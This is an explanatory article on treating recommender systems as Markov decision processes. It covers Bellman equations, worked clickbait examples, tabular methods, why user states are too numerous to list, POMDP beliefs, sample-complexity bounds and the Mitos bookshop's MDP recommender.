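# Recommender systems as sequential decision problems: why user state is too large to enumerate and what approximations are used

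## The recommendation problem as a Markov decision process

A recommender system is software that selects items such as videos, products or posts to show a particular user. Online shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks use them because their catalogues are too long for anyone to browse. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a common design in which the service logs what it showed and how people reacted, trains a statistical model on the log to predict how a given user will respond to a given item, then scores the candidate items and shows the highest-scoring ones.

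Such a model predicts whether the user will click, but the service has to decide what to show her, taking into account what she will do afterwards. The item she is most likely to click is guaranteed to be the right choice only if the recommendation doesn't affect her later behaviour. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 2002) gives the example of an electronics shop that can suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6. Ranking by predicted purchase puts the recorder first. But camera owners go on to buy accessories and recorder owners do not, so the camera may earn the shop more overall. A games console is less likely to sell, but may earn more than both because its owner will come back for game cartridges.

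*Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, a survey of 97 papers by Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), reports wide agreement that the exchange between user and system is better treated as a decision problem spread over time than as a prediction problem. A recommender built on prediction is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the user's immediate response.

### The parts of the model

The standard mathematical model for repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, usually with a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

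The state is what the decision-maker needs to know. For a recommender, this is the user state, which includes everything about a user at one moment that affects how they will respond to recommendations, now and later. The Markov condition requires that the next state depend only on the present state and action. This constrains the description of the state more than it constrains the user. If a film the user watched last month still affects their choices today, the model is wrong unless the state includes that film. In practice, researchers use a less complete description. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines the state as the sequence of items the user has interacted with so far.

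An action is a recommendation, in the simplest case of a single item. The reward is a number that scores the user's response. The operator of the service chooses what it measures, such as clicks, purchases or the profit on a sale. Operators have been moving towards signals that take longer to observe. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) mentions long-term revenue for shops, retention for subscription services and habitual use for social platforms. It also mentions a podcast recommender that served its users better by optimising their engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation.

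The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that a user in state $s$ who receives recommendation $a$ moves to state $s'$. In the model of Shani and colleagues, the state changes whether the shopper takes the suggested item or picks something else, and the recommendation affects only how likely each choice is.

A policy is a rule that says what to recommend in each state. To compare policies, the service has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. It does this with a discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35, and an endless stream of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. At $\gamma = 0$ the recommender is myopic and counts only the immediate reward; near 1, it gives later rewards almost the same weight as present ones. Rawat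 (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about somebody's preferences, whereas engineers often just tune it. For a recommender, setting it is a business decision about how much to value next month's rewards.

If recommendations had no effect on the next state, a Markov decision process would be unnecessary, since taking the best immediate reward every time would also maximise the total. Engineers often assume this and frame recommendation as a contextual bandit, which Rawat calls "a modeling choice, not a fact about the world". A contextual bandit is a one-step problem in which the system receives a user's details, picks an item and records a click or a rating.

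### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the discounted sum of rewards that the service can expect from a user who starts in state $s$, as long as it keeps to the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected sum if the service first recommends $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Let $V^*(s)$ stand for the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$. It satisfies an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957, the Bellman optimality equation:

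$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the recommendation that makes this total largest. Each state has one such equation.

The unknown $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equations, but as Rawat recounts, David Blackwell proved in 1965 that they have exactly one bounded solution when $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Putting two different guesses at $V^*$ through the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeating the operation from any starting guess converges to this solution. Blackwell also showed that, with finitely many actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the service does not need to keep a record of how the user reached that state.

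Once the service has $V^*$, it can choose the best item for the long run by looking only one step ahead. For each item, it adds the immediate reward to the expected discounted value of the next state, then shows the item with the highest total.

### An engaged user and a bored one

Suppose a user is always either engaged or bored, the service can tell which, and it can offer two kinds of item. The figures below are invented, and the discount factor is 0.9.

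| User state | Recommendation | User pays | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Clickbait | 1.0 | Becomes bored with probability 0.5, otherwise stays engaged |
| Engaged | Solid content | 0.8 | Stays engaged |
| Bored | Clickbait | 0.3 | Stays bored |
| Bored | Solid content | 0.2 | Recovers with probability 0.5, otherwise stays bored |

Clickbait earns more on the spot in both states, so a myopic recommender always shows clickbait. What is that worth? A bored user never recovers and pays 0.3 for ever, which comes to $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3.0$. For an engaged user the value solves

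$$V(\text{engaged}) = 1.0 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{engaged}) + 0.5 \times 3.0\,]$$

and the answer is about 4.27.

If the service instead always shows solid content, an engaged user stays engaged and gives a reward of 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8.0$. For a bored user, $V(\text{bored}) = 0.2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5 \times 8.0 + 0.5\,V(\text{bored})\,]$, which gives about 6.91. Starting with an engaged user, the myopic policy's total is little more than half of 8.0.

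Beating clickbait does not make a policy optimal, because the service could also mix the two, for instance by showing clickbait to engaged users and solid content to bored ones. The Bellman equation deals with every alternative at once. Take the values 8.0 and 6.91 and put them into the right-hand side:

- For an engaged user, solid content gives $0.8 + 0.9 \times 8.0 = 8.0$, and clickbait gives $1.0 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 8.0 + 0.5 \times 6.91) \approx 7.71$.
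- For a bored user, solid content gives 6.91 again, and clickbait gives $0.3 + 0.9 \times 6.91 \approx 6.52$.

Solid content attains the maximum in both states, and the maximum equals the value that went in. The figures therefore solve the Bellman equation, and since it has only one solution, always showing solid content is optimal. (The mixed policy is worth 6.4 from the engaged state.)

The margin in the engaged state is narrow, 8.0 against 7.71, and the result depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Solid content is best in both states only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the best policy is to show bored users solid content until they are engaged again, then show them clickbait. Below 0.25, the best policy is to show everyone clickbait. Clickbait would also be the better choice if it brought users back more often.

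### Two ways to find the best policy

With two states and two actions there are four policies that assign one action to each state, and anyone can check them all. The number grows quickly. With 50 states and 50 actions in each, Rawat counts about $10^{85}$. Ronald Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, avoids the search by alternating two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy by computing the value of every state under it. This means solving one linear equation per state, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains, with as many equations as unknowns.
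2. Improve the policy. In each state, switch to the action with the highest reward plus discounted next value, using the values from step 1.

The procedure stops when a round changes no state's action. Howard proved that every earlier round yields a strictly better policy, so the procedure must eventually stop because the number of policies is finite.

If the example starts from the myopic policy, evaluation gives values of 4.27 for the engaged state and 3.0 for the bored state. Switching to solid content yields $0.8 + 0.9 \times 4.27 \approx 4.65$ in the engaged state and $0.2 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 4.27 + 0.5 \times 3.0) \approx 3.47$ in the bored state. Both are higher than the current values, so the policy switches to solid content in both states. A second evaluation gives 8.0 and 6.91, and the procedure ends because no further improvement is possible under the Bellman check.

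Policy iteration also makes it harder to separate myopic recommenders from long-run ones. Suppose a service predicts a long-term measure for each item, such as the user's total payments over the coming year, and shows the item with the highest prediction without planning further ahead. Its logs reflect the policy it currently follows, so training the predictor on them serves as the evaluation step, and ranking by the predictions serves as the improvement step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that, under mild assumptions, a service that deploys, logs and retrains in this way will end up at the same optimum as an explicit long-run optimiser. In the example, one accurate round of retraining on discounted total payments would be enough to abandon clickbait, provided the log held some solid items to learn from. On this argument, the important property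 of such a system is the longest horizon among the measures it predicts. It is less clear how far the argument applies to real platforms, which also filter and re-rank their lists for variety. The paper leaves open how much this weakens the effect.

Policy iteration as Howard designed it needs the transition probabilities, which no service has in advance. Q-learning does without them. Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces the method to Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The service keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, where every entry is its current estimate of an action value. The entries can all start at zero. At each step the service observes the state $s$, recommends $a$, records the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and corrects a single entry:

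$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old entry. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted best entry in the next state's row. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and every table entry starts at zero. The service shows clickbait to an engaged user, receives a reward of 1.0, and the user becomes bored. The entry for that state and action rises to 0.5. The service then shows the bored user solid content, receives a reward of 0.2, and the user recovers. The new estimate is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, so this entry rises to 0.325. The update credits solid content with part of the future value of restoring engagement. Next, the service shows the engaged user solid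 content, and the same arithmetic raises that entry to 0.625, above the entry for clickbait. Another clickbait item bores the user again but raises the clickbait entry to 0.90, making it the higher of the two. Early rankings are therefore unreliable. The entries settle at 8.0, 7.71, 6.91 and 6.52 only if the service keeps trying both actions in both states and shrinks $\alpha$ at a suitable rate.

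The update always uses the highest value in the next state's row, whatever the service actually shows next. The service can therefore try poor recommendations and still learn the values of the optimal policy. But real customers see those recommendations, and Shani and colleagues thought a commercial site was unlikely to tolerate irrelevant ones for as long as the learning takes.

In these forms, policy iteration and Q-learning are tabular methods, which keep a separate entry for every state or every state-action pair. The table in this example had two rows, one for an engaged user and one for a bored user. A table for real users needs a row for every state a person can be in.

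## Why user states cannot be listed in a table

Before a service can build a table for real users, it must decide what each row records, which determines the number of rows.

### Counting the rows

If a shop describes each customer by the last $k$ items they bought, in order, then $N$ items on sale give $N^k$ possible states. The online bookshop that Shani and colleagues worked with had 15,231 titles in its largest test. A shop learns little about a reader from three purchases, but they already allow $15{,}231^3$ combinations, or about 3.5 trillion. Q-learning also needs a column for each book the shop could recommend, so its table would have about $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ entries. With five purchases, there would be about $8 \times 10^{20}$ states.

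A video service usually records more than this. Say it has a million items and logs, at each step, which item it showed and which of five responses the user gave. Each step then has five million possible outcomes. On a short-video app, a user might go through 50 steps in one evening. The number of possible sequences of 50 steps is $(5 \times 10^6)^{50}$, or about $10^{335}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

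Each new fact in the description of a user multiplies the number of states by the number of values the fact can take. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Thirty yes-or-no facts give $2^{30}$ states, a little over a billion, so a table would have about one row for each YouTube user reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). Ten more yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of rows by about a thousand, while the number of users stayed the same. Policy iteration can be impractical for the same reason. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, that number grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the problem.

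By the early 2000s, researchers had partly solved this problem by storing the effect of each variable separately instead of listing every combination. Shani and colleagues judged that these factored methods did not suit their shop. The methods work best with many variables that each take a few values, but the shop had three variables with thousands of values each. The values were also correlated, because people who buy one book tend to buy others like it.

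### Histories that never repeat

Keeping only the last $k$ choices is already an approximation, since an older purchase may still matter. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* that the complete history of observations and actions always works as a state, whatever system produced it. But the history gets longer with every recommendation, so no finite list covers all the histories a user might accumulate. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) describes the set of histories as "often very large or infinite", so it estimates values from features of a history instead of estimating a value for each history separately.

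Another drawback of a full history is that a user can never return to it. Q-learning improves a table entry a little on each visit, but a user passes through each row only once. A second visit has to come from a different person who saw the same items in the same order and reacted in the same way. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *MBCAL*, a study from the Chinese search company Baidu, when they tried to measure the effect of a single recommendation. They wanted to compare a logged session with one that differed only in that item, but no log contains such a pair because no user goes through the same session twice. They trained a model of user behaviour to simulate the missing session.

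Some features would need infinitely many rows even without a history. Watch time, the hour of the day and the time since the last visit vary continuously, so a designer has to divide them into bands to fit them in a table. Twenty such measurements with ten bands each give $10^{20}$ states. Wider bands reduce the number of states but group together users who differ more.

### Alice and Bob

Even a service with unlimited storage would be missing part of the user state. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform has shown them the same three articles about politics at their university, and both have clicked on all three. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely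 than Bob to read an article about federal politics, but the platform's records for the two are identical, so any policy based on those records treats them identically.

For example, suppose Alice clicks on the politics article with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.1, and each clicks on another item with probability 0.3. A service that cannot tell them apart does best by showing both the politics article, which averages $(0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35$ clicks per person. If it could tell them apart, it would show Alice the politics article and Bob the other item, and average $(0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45$. More data of the same kind would not close this gap, because a million users with this record, half like Alice and half like Bob, would only give the service a more precise estimate of 0.35.

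The service might add the missing information to the state, in this case by logging who appears in each photo, but Kasirzadeh and Evans write that no practical redesign of the state can easily remove the influence of hidden interests. Their claim seems right for motives, moods and beliefs, which the service can only infer from behaviour.

### Planning over beliefs

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It keeps the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but the decision-maker no longer sees the state. It sees an observation, such as a click, whose probability $O(o \mid s, a)$ depends on the hidden state $s$ and the recommendation $a$. In place of the state, it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every hidden state. If the user responds according to their state at the moment of the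 recommendation and then moves to a new state, the belief after seeing response $o$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, O(o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s} O(o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The factor $O(o \mid s,a)$ gives more weight to states in which the response was likely, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ accounts for the possibility that the recommendation changed the user, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

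Suppose the service starts with a belief of 0.5 that a user is like Alice, and that interests stay fixed for now. It shows the politics article. The belief rises to $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.35 \approx 0.86$ if the user clicks and falls to $0.4 \times 0.5 / 0.65 \approx 0.31$ if not. A second politics recommendation would have a click probability of about 0.53 for users who clicked and 0.25 for those who didn't. The service therefore shows politics again to the first group and the other item, which has a click probability of 0.3, to the second. The average click probability for this second recommendation is 0.38, compared with 0.35 if the service ignores the first response. If the service had shown the other item first, the response would not have changed its belief, because both types are equally likely to click on that item. Planning over beliefs therefore takes into account what a recommendation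 reveals about the user as well as the chance of a click.

Interests may also change. If each politics article gives a user like Bob a one-in-ten chance of becoming interested in politics, the belief after a click is about 0.87 instead of 0.86. Kasirzadeh and Evans model this influence of recommendations on hidden interests, and their argument about user tampering depends on it.

Control theorists have known since the 1960s that the belief can serve as the state of an ordinary, fully observed MDP, so an exact solution exists in principle. But beliefs form a continuum, so a table cannot list them all. With two types of user, a belief is one number between 0 and 1, and with 20 types it is 19 numbers. Rounding every probability to the nearest hundredth would still leave about $5 \times 10^{21}$ rows for 20 types.

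Exact algorithms avoid listing beliefs by using the shape of the value function. For a single recommendation to a user who is like Alice with probability $b$, politics earns $0.1 + 0.5b$ and the other item earns 0.3. These are two straight lines that cross at $b = 0.4$, and the higher line gives the best choice at every belief. When the service plans further ahead, the value function is still made of straight pieces, but there can be many more of them. Subramanian and colleagues report that, in the worst case, these algorithms take time exponential in the number of hidden states. Other methods compute values only for a sample of beliefs.

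Both kinds of method assume that the service knows $P$ and $O$, which it needs to update a belief. A recommender has to estimate them from behaviour, without ever seeing the hidden states. Shani and colleagues thought a POMDP was a better model of their customers than the one they used, but considered the overhead significant.

### How much data a table needs

Memory is a smaller problem than the row counts suggest. Storing a four-byte value for every possible three-book sequence would take 14 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. The bookshop's whole model took only 138 megabytes because it stored rows only for sequences supported by its data. There were 89,221 of these, about one in 40 million of the possible sequences, and the shop had no values to store for the rest.

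In a table, data from one row doesn't change the estimates for any other. A customer who bought books x, y and z and a customer who bought w, y and z are in different rows, so the shop can't use what it learns from the first to improve its estimates for the second. Even pooling customers who share a row is an approximation. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* notes that, strictly, every user is a separate MDP with their own transition probabilities, and that few if any users generate enough experience for a service to learn from them alone.

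Theorists have worked out how many observations a tabular method needs. The usual setting is generous to the learner. It may pick any state and any action and ask for a fresh sample of what happens next, as if a shop could summon a customer with any purchase history it liked. Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner wants a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every state, and accepts a probability $\delta$ of failure. The number of samples it needs is of the order of

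$$\frac{S A \,\log(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, obtained this rate for estimating action values. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the most obvious method achieves it for policies at every useful level of precision. This method counts how often each transition occurs, treats the frequencies as the true probabilities and solves the resulting MDP. No algorithm can do much better on all MDPs of that size. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that with substantially fewer samples, every algorithm fails on at least one of them at least a quarter of the time.

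Zurek and Chen also give an explicit constant, so we can calculate their bound. The table below uses a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the largest possible total reward 10. The target is a policy within 1 of the best with 95% probability. The last column gives the number of samples their theorem guarantees is enough. The column before it gives a rough minimum, $SA/(1-\gamma)$, from *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can find a meaningful policy with fewer samples than this.

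| What the state records | Entries in the table | Rough floor | Guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged or bored, with two kinds of item | 4 | 40 | $3.9 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Last book bought | $2.3 \times 10^{8}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{9}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Last two books | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Last three books | $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

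The two columns are far apart because the guarantee includes a large constant from the proof. Solving the clickbait example would not actually take 39 million samples. But even the floor is too high to be practical for the shop, where about 900 customers a day put books in their baskets, about two each. At that rate, reaching the floor would take about 3,500 years for the last book alone and more than 800 billion years for the last three books.

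Looking further ahead also requires more data. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples needed by a thousand for the same $\varepsilon$. Even if the shop lets $\varepsilon$ grow in proportion to the largest possible total, which rises from 10 to 100, it still needs ten times as many samples.

These bounds are worst-case results for MDPs in which any state can behave quite differently from any other. Real readers are far more regular than that. Most three-book sequences will never occur, so a shop has little need to value them accurately. The bounds rule out long-run planning only for methods that assume nothing about which users resemble each other.

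### What a smaller state has to keep

If a service must treat some users alike, it needs to know when this is safe. A state abstraction is a rule that maps many detailed states to one. The same idea applies to histories, where a compression function turns the history $h_t$ into a shorter summary $z_t$. Subramanian and colleagues call the summary an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and every action:

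$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The summary must predict the immediate reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. A service that plans with such a summary gets the same action values as it would by planning with the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* calls for the same two properties, at least approximately, in the features that describe a YouTube user.

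The summary does not have to predict everything the service will observe. If a user's choice of profile picture has no bearing on their future clicks, or on anything else that bears on those clicks, the service can leave that choice out of the summary, even though it can then no longer predict the user's next picture.

In the clickbait example, a summary fails if it merges the engaged and bored states into one. The merged state predicts its own next value perfectly, since it has only one possible value, but it does not predict the reward, because engaged users yield more reward than bored ones. Every recommendation in the merged model leads back to the same state, so the service chooses clickbait for its higher immediate reward. An engaged user is then worth 4.27 instead of 8.0. The service follows this myopic policy even though it still plans for the long run with a discount factor of 0.9,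 because its state does not distinguish bored users from engaged ones. The two original states had the same best action, solid content, so sharing a best action is not enough to make a merger safe.

Few users are exactly alike, so a practical theory has to allow for small differences. Abel and colleagues merge two states when their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. They prove that the best policy for the merged problem, applied to the original one, loses at most

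$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in any state. At a discount factor of 0.9 this is $200\varepsilon$. To be sure of losing no more than 1 out of a possible 10, the service may merge only users whose action values agree to within 0.005. In the clickbait example the action values of the two states differ by up to 1.19, and the bound allows a loss of 238, which is no constraint when the maximum is 10. The actual loss is about 3.9 at worst.

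The bound is also hard to use, since checking the condition requires the optimal action values of the unmerged problem, and a service that had those would not need to merge anything. Abel and colleagues offer an alternative that compares rewards and transition probabilities, which a service can estimate without solving the problem first. For states that agree to within $\varepsilon$ on these, the loss is at most

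$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,[\,1 + \gamma(S - 1)\,]}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

This bound again depends on the number of states, because small errors in the probabilities of many different next states can add up. For the bookshop's 3.5 trillion states, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-15}$, and no service could estimate probabilities that precisely.

Subramanian and colleagues extend the theory to hidden states. They show that a summary of the history that nearly meets the two conditions leads to a policy with a bounded loss, and that a system can learn such a summary from data. They say that two popular shortcuts, acting on the last few observations and feeding the history to a recurrent neural network, had no such guarantee.

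In practice, whether a state representation is good enough is largely a matter of judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* argues that the features of a mature click predictor usually meet both conditions, because engineers have spent years finding what helps predict a response, and that designers can often confirm self-prediction by looking at what the features mean. The argument is stronger for the reward condition than for self-prediction, because a team that tunes its features to predict the next click has no reason to keep one that matters only a month later, such as a count of the clickbait a still-engaged user has seen. A service can test for such gaps by adding older records to the state and checking whether its predictions of the reward and the next state improve. The test works only for things the service has logged, so it would miss any difference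 between Alice and Bob that does not show up in their records.

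## 2001 to 2005: the last few purchases stand in for the user

The simplest way to shorten a user's history is to keep only the most recent part. Around 2000, most recommenders treated a customer's past purchases as an unordered collection. Zimdars, Chickering and Meek (2001), in *Using Temporal Data for Making Recommendations*, tested whether order helps, using records of visits to the news site MSNBC and to Microsoft's research site. They trained decision trees to predict a visitor's next page from the last one, three or five pages, plus a list of every page the visitor had already seen.

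These trees gave the next page visited a higher rank, on average, than trees trained without order did. Using five pages of history instead of one did not improve the ranking, perhaps because visitors mostly follow links from the current page. Zimdars and colleagues warned against concluding that only recent pages mattered, because the list of earlier pages also strongly influenced the predictions.

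In 2002, Shani and colleagues moved from predicting a customer's next choice to planning for it, using an MDP whose state is the customer's last few purchases. That August they deployed it at Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop. The order of purchases mattered there too. Customers who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science fiction author who draws on mythology, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu myths, but buyers of mythology books did not seem to go on to buy Zelazny.

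### Estimating the next purchase

The state at Mitos was the last three books the customer bought, in order. A customer in state $\langle x,y,z\rangle$ who buys $w$ moves to $\langle y,z,w\rangle$, which no longer includes $x$. New customers start with three blanks. Shani and colleagues left out age and gender, though they thought both might help.

They first built a model of what customers buy when nobody recommends anything. The obvious estimate comes from counting:

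$$p(w \mid x,y,z) = \frac{\text{count}(x,y,z,w)}{\text{count}(x,y,z)}$$

If 20 customers bought $x$, $y$ and $z$ in that order and five of them bought $w$ next, the estimated probability of $w$ after that sequence is 0.25. But most sequences occur once or never, and the counts alone predicted poorly. Predicting the next word of a sentence from the words before it involves the same problem, and Shani and colleagues borrowed two of their three fixes from that field.

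Skipping also counts later purchases, but gives them less weight. The first purchase after a three-book sequence counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4, and so on. Suppose only one customer has bought $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order, and that customer then bought $d$, $e$ and $f$. Plain counting gives $d$ a probability of 1 after $\langle a,b,c\rangle$. With skipping, the counts are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the probabilities are about 0.57 for $d$, 0.29 for $e$ and 0.14 for $f$.

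"An MDP-Based Recommender System" presents similarity clustering, which shares data between rows of the table, as a method not found in earlier work. Two states score 2 points if their first books match, 3 if their second books match and 4 if their third books match, so recent purchases count for more. The states $\langle x,y,z\rangle$ and $\langle w,y,z\rangle$ score 7, and a state compared with itself scores 9. The new estimate for a state is half its own old estimate and half an average over all states, weighted by these scores.

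For example, suppose everyone in state $\langle x,y,z\rangle$ bought $p$ next, while buyers in $\langle w,y,z\rangle$ split evenly between $p$ and $q$. If no other state is similar, the weighted average for $q$ is $7 \times 0.5/(9+7) \approx 0.22$, and clustering raises the probability of $q$ after $\langle x,y,z\rangle$ from zero to half of that, 0.11. The method averages probabilities rather than counts, so a sequence that occurred once has as much influence as an equally similar one that occurred 500 times.

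The final repair combines predictions from histories of different lengths. Three books describe a customer better than one does, but the shop has far more data on what customers buy after a single book than after a particular sequence of three. Shani and colleagues therefore made separate predictions from the last book, the last two and the last three, and averaged them.

They tested the predictions on old sales records after removing every title with fewer than 100 sales, which left 116 books and 10,820 customers. With all three repairs, their model beat every version they tried of a commercial Microsoft tool, including versions that used the method of Zimdars and colleagues. They left out that method's list of all earlier choices because the list made predictions worse in their preliminary tests, the opposite of what Zimdars and colleagues had found. Their model also beat a version of itself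 that ignored order. Mixing and clustering helped on both purchase and browsing records, but skipping helped only on purchases.

Shani and colleagues called their weighting functions ad hoc. They noticed that the resulting probabilities were useful for ranking books but not calibrated, meaning that books with a predicted 10% chance of selling did not sell 10% of the time. The right ranking is enough for a shop that just shows the likeliest books, but an MDP multiplies the probabilities by profits, so errors in their size can change which book it recommends.

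### Adding the effect of a recommendation

The model so far describes customers who shop without recommendations, but an MDP must also specify how customers respond to them. Mitos had no records of this, so Shani and colleagues started by assuming that recommending a book multiplies the chance that the customer buys it by some $\alpha$ above 1, and that recommending something else multiplies that chance by some $\beta$ below 1. With the remaining probability, the customer buys nothing and stays in the same state. The reward is the shop's net profit on the book sold.

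A single $\alpha$ for all books could push the total probability above 1. They used instead

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{0.001}{p(r)}$$

where $p(r)$ is the book's share of all purchases. This adds most to books that a particular customer is unusually likely to want. Take two books that a customer would each buy with probability 0.05. If one is a bestseller with 2% of all purchases, recommending it raises the probability to 0.0525. If the other has 0.1% of purchases, recommending it raises the probability to 0.10. Shani and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as slightly larger than 1, but for a title with an average share of sales in a shop with 15,231 titles, the formula gives about 16. They then solved for $\beta$, and where the answer came out negative they substituted a tiny positive number and rescaled the probabilities.

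These were only starting values. Every two or three weeks the shop's administrator updated them from records of recommendations and purchases. To get data on books it would not otherwise show, the system put its best choice first in a list of three and drew the other two at random, favouring books with higher values. The update formula printed in the 2005 paper divides by the number of times customers bought a book. This may be a slip in the write-up, since calculating the probability of a purchase requires dividing by the number of times the shop recommended the book.

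### Why the shop could choose books one at a time

With 15,231 titles, there are about 590 billion possible lists of three, and policy iteration has to find the best list for every state. Shani and colleagues avoided this search by assuming that a customer's chance of buying a book depends on the state and on whether the book is on the list, but not on the other books on it.

Write $p_{\text{in}}(s,r)$ for the chance that a customer in state $s$ buys $r$ when it is on the list, and $p_{\text{out}}(s,r)$ for the chance when it isn't. Let $s \cdot r$ be the state after buying $r$, and $R(s)$ the profit on the last book bought. In their calculation a customer who buys nothing adds nothing further, so the value of showing list $L$ is

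$$R(s) + \gamma \Big[ \sum_{r \in L} p_{\text{in}}(s,r)\,V(s \cdot r) + \sum_{r \notin L} p_{\text{out}}(s,r)\,V(s \cdot r) \Big]$$

Adding a book to the list moves it from the second sum to the first and changes the bracket by

$$\Delta(s,r) = \big[\,p_{\text{in}}(s,r) - p_{\text{out}}(s,r)\,\big]\,V(s \cdot r)$$

This change doesn't depend on what else is on the list, so the best list holds the three books with the largest $\Delta$. Any other list includes a book with a smaller $\Delta$ than one it leaves out, and swapping the two would raise the total by $\gamma$ times the difference. The shop therefore calculates one number per book for each state, without comparing whole lists.

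The formula favours books that sell because of the recommendation. Suppose a customer will buy a bestseller with probability 0.30 if the shop recommends it and 0.28 if not, and an obscure novel with probability 0.06 if recommended and 0.01 if not. If either sale leads to a state worth 100 shekels, $\Delta$ is 2 for the bestseller and 5 for the novel. The shop recommends the novel, although 94% of customers will turn it down. Shani and colleagues worried that customers who keep seeing books they don't want might stop looking at recommendations. The MDP could not take this into account, because its state held only the last three purchases, which don't show whether a customer still looks at them. Shani and colleagues considered adding a small reward for each accepted recommendation, or requiring a minimum purchase probability, but did not find either necessary at Mitos.

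They also doubted the independence assumption. A reasonably priced cookery book may look like a bargain beside several expensive ones, and each book probably sells less as the list gets longer. Later work on slates dealt with items that compete for the same choice.

### Storing only what customers had done

The shop stored only the 89,221 three-book sequences that its data supported, out of trillions possible. Shani and colleagues counted 79,640 two-book states, so adding the third book multiplied the number of possible states by 15,231 but the number of stored states by only 1.12. Each three-book state had an average of 3.92 recorded successors, for a total of about 350,000 transitions, while two-book states had an average of 11.98 successors. The version the shop used during the live test had only about 25,000 states for two-book and three-book histories combined.

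Policy iteration on these states finished after a few rounds. Purchases tend to run in one direction, as with Zelazny and the mythology books, so customers seldom return to an earlier state, and the procedure does not have to pass values around long loops. Building the model for all 15,231 titles took 112 seconds, compared with 3,504 for the Microsoft tool. Because the system looked up lists prepared in advance, it could make 250 recommendations a second, compared with the tool's 23.

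Skipping and clustering gave unrecorded sequences some probability, so the calculation still needed values for them. Shani and colleagues set the value of such a state to the immediate profit on its last book, as if the customer would never buy again. When a real customer reached an unrecorded state, the system computed recommendations then, using the same three repairs.

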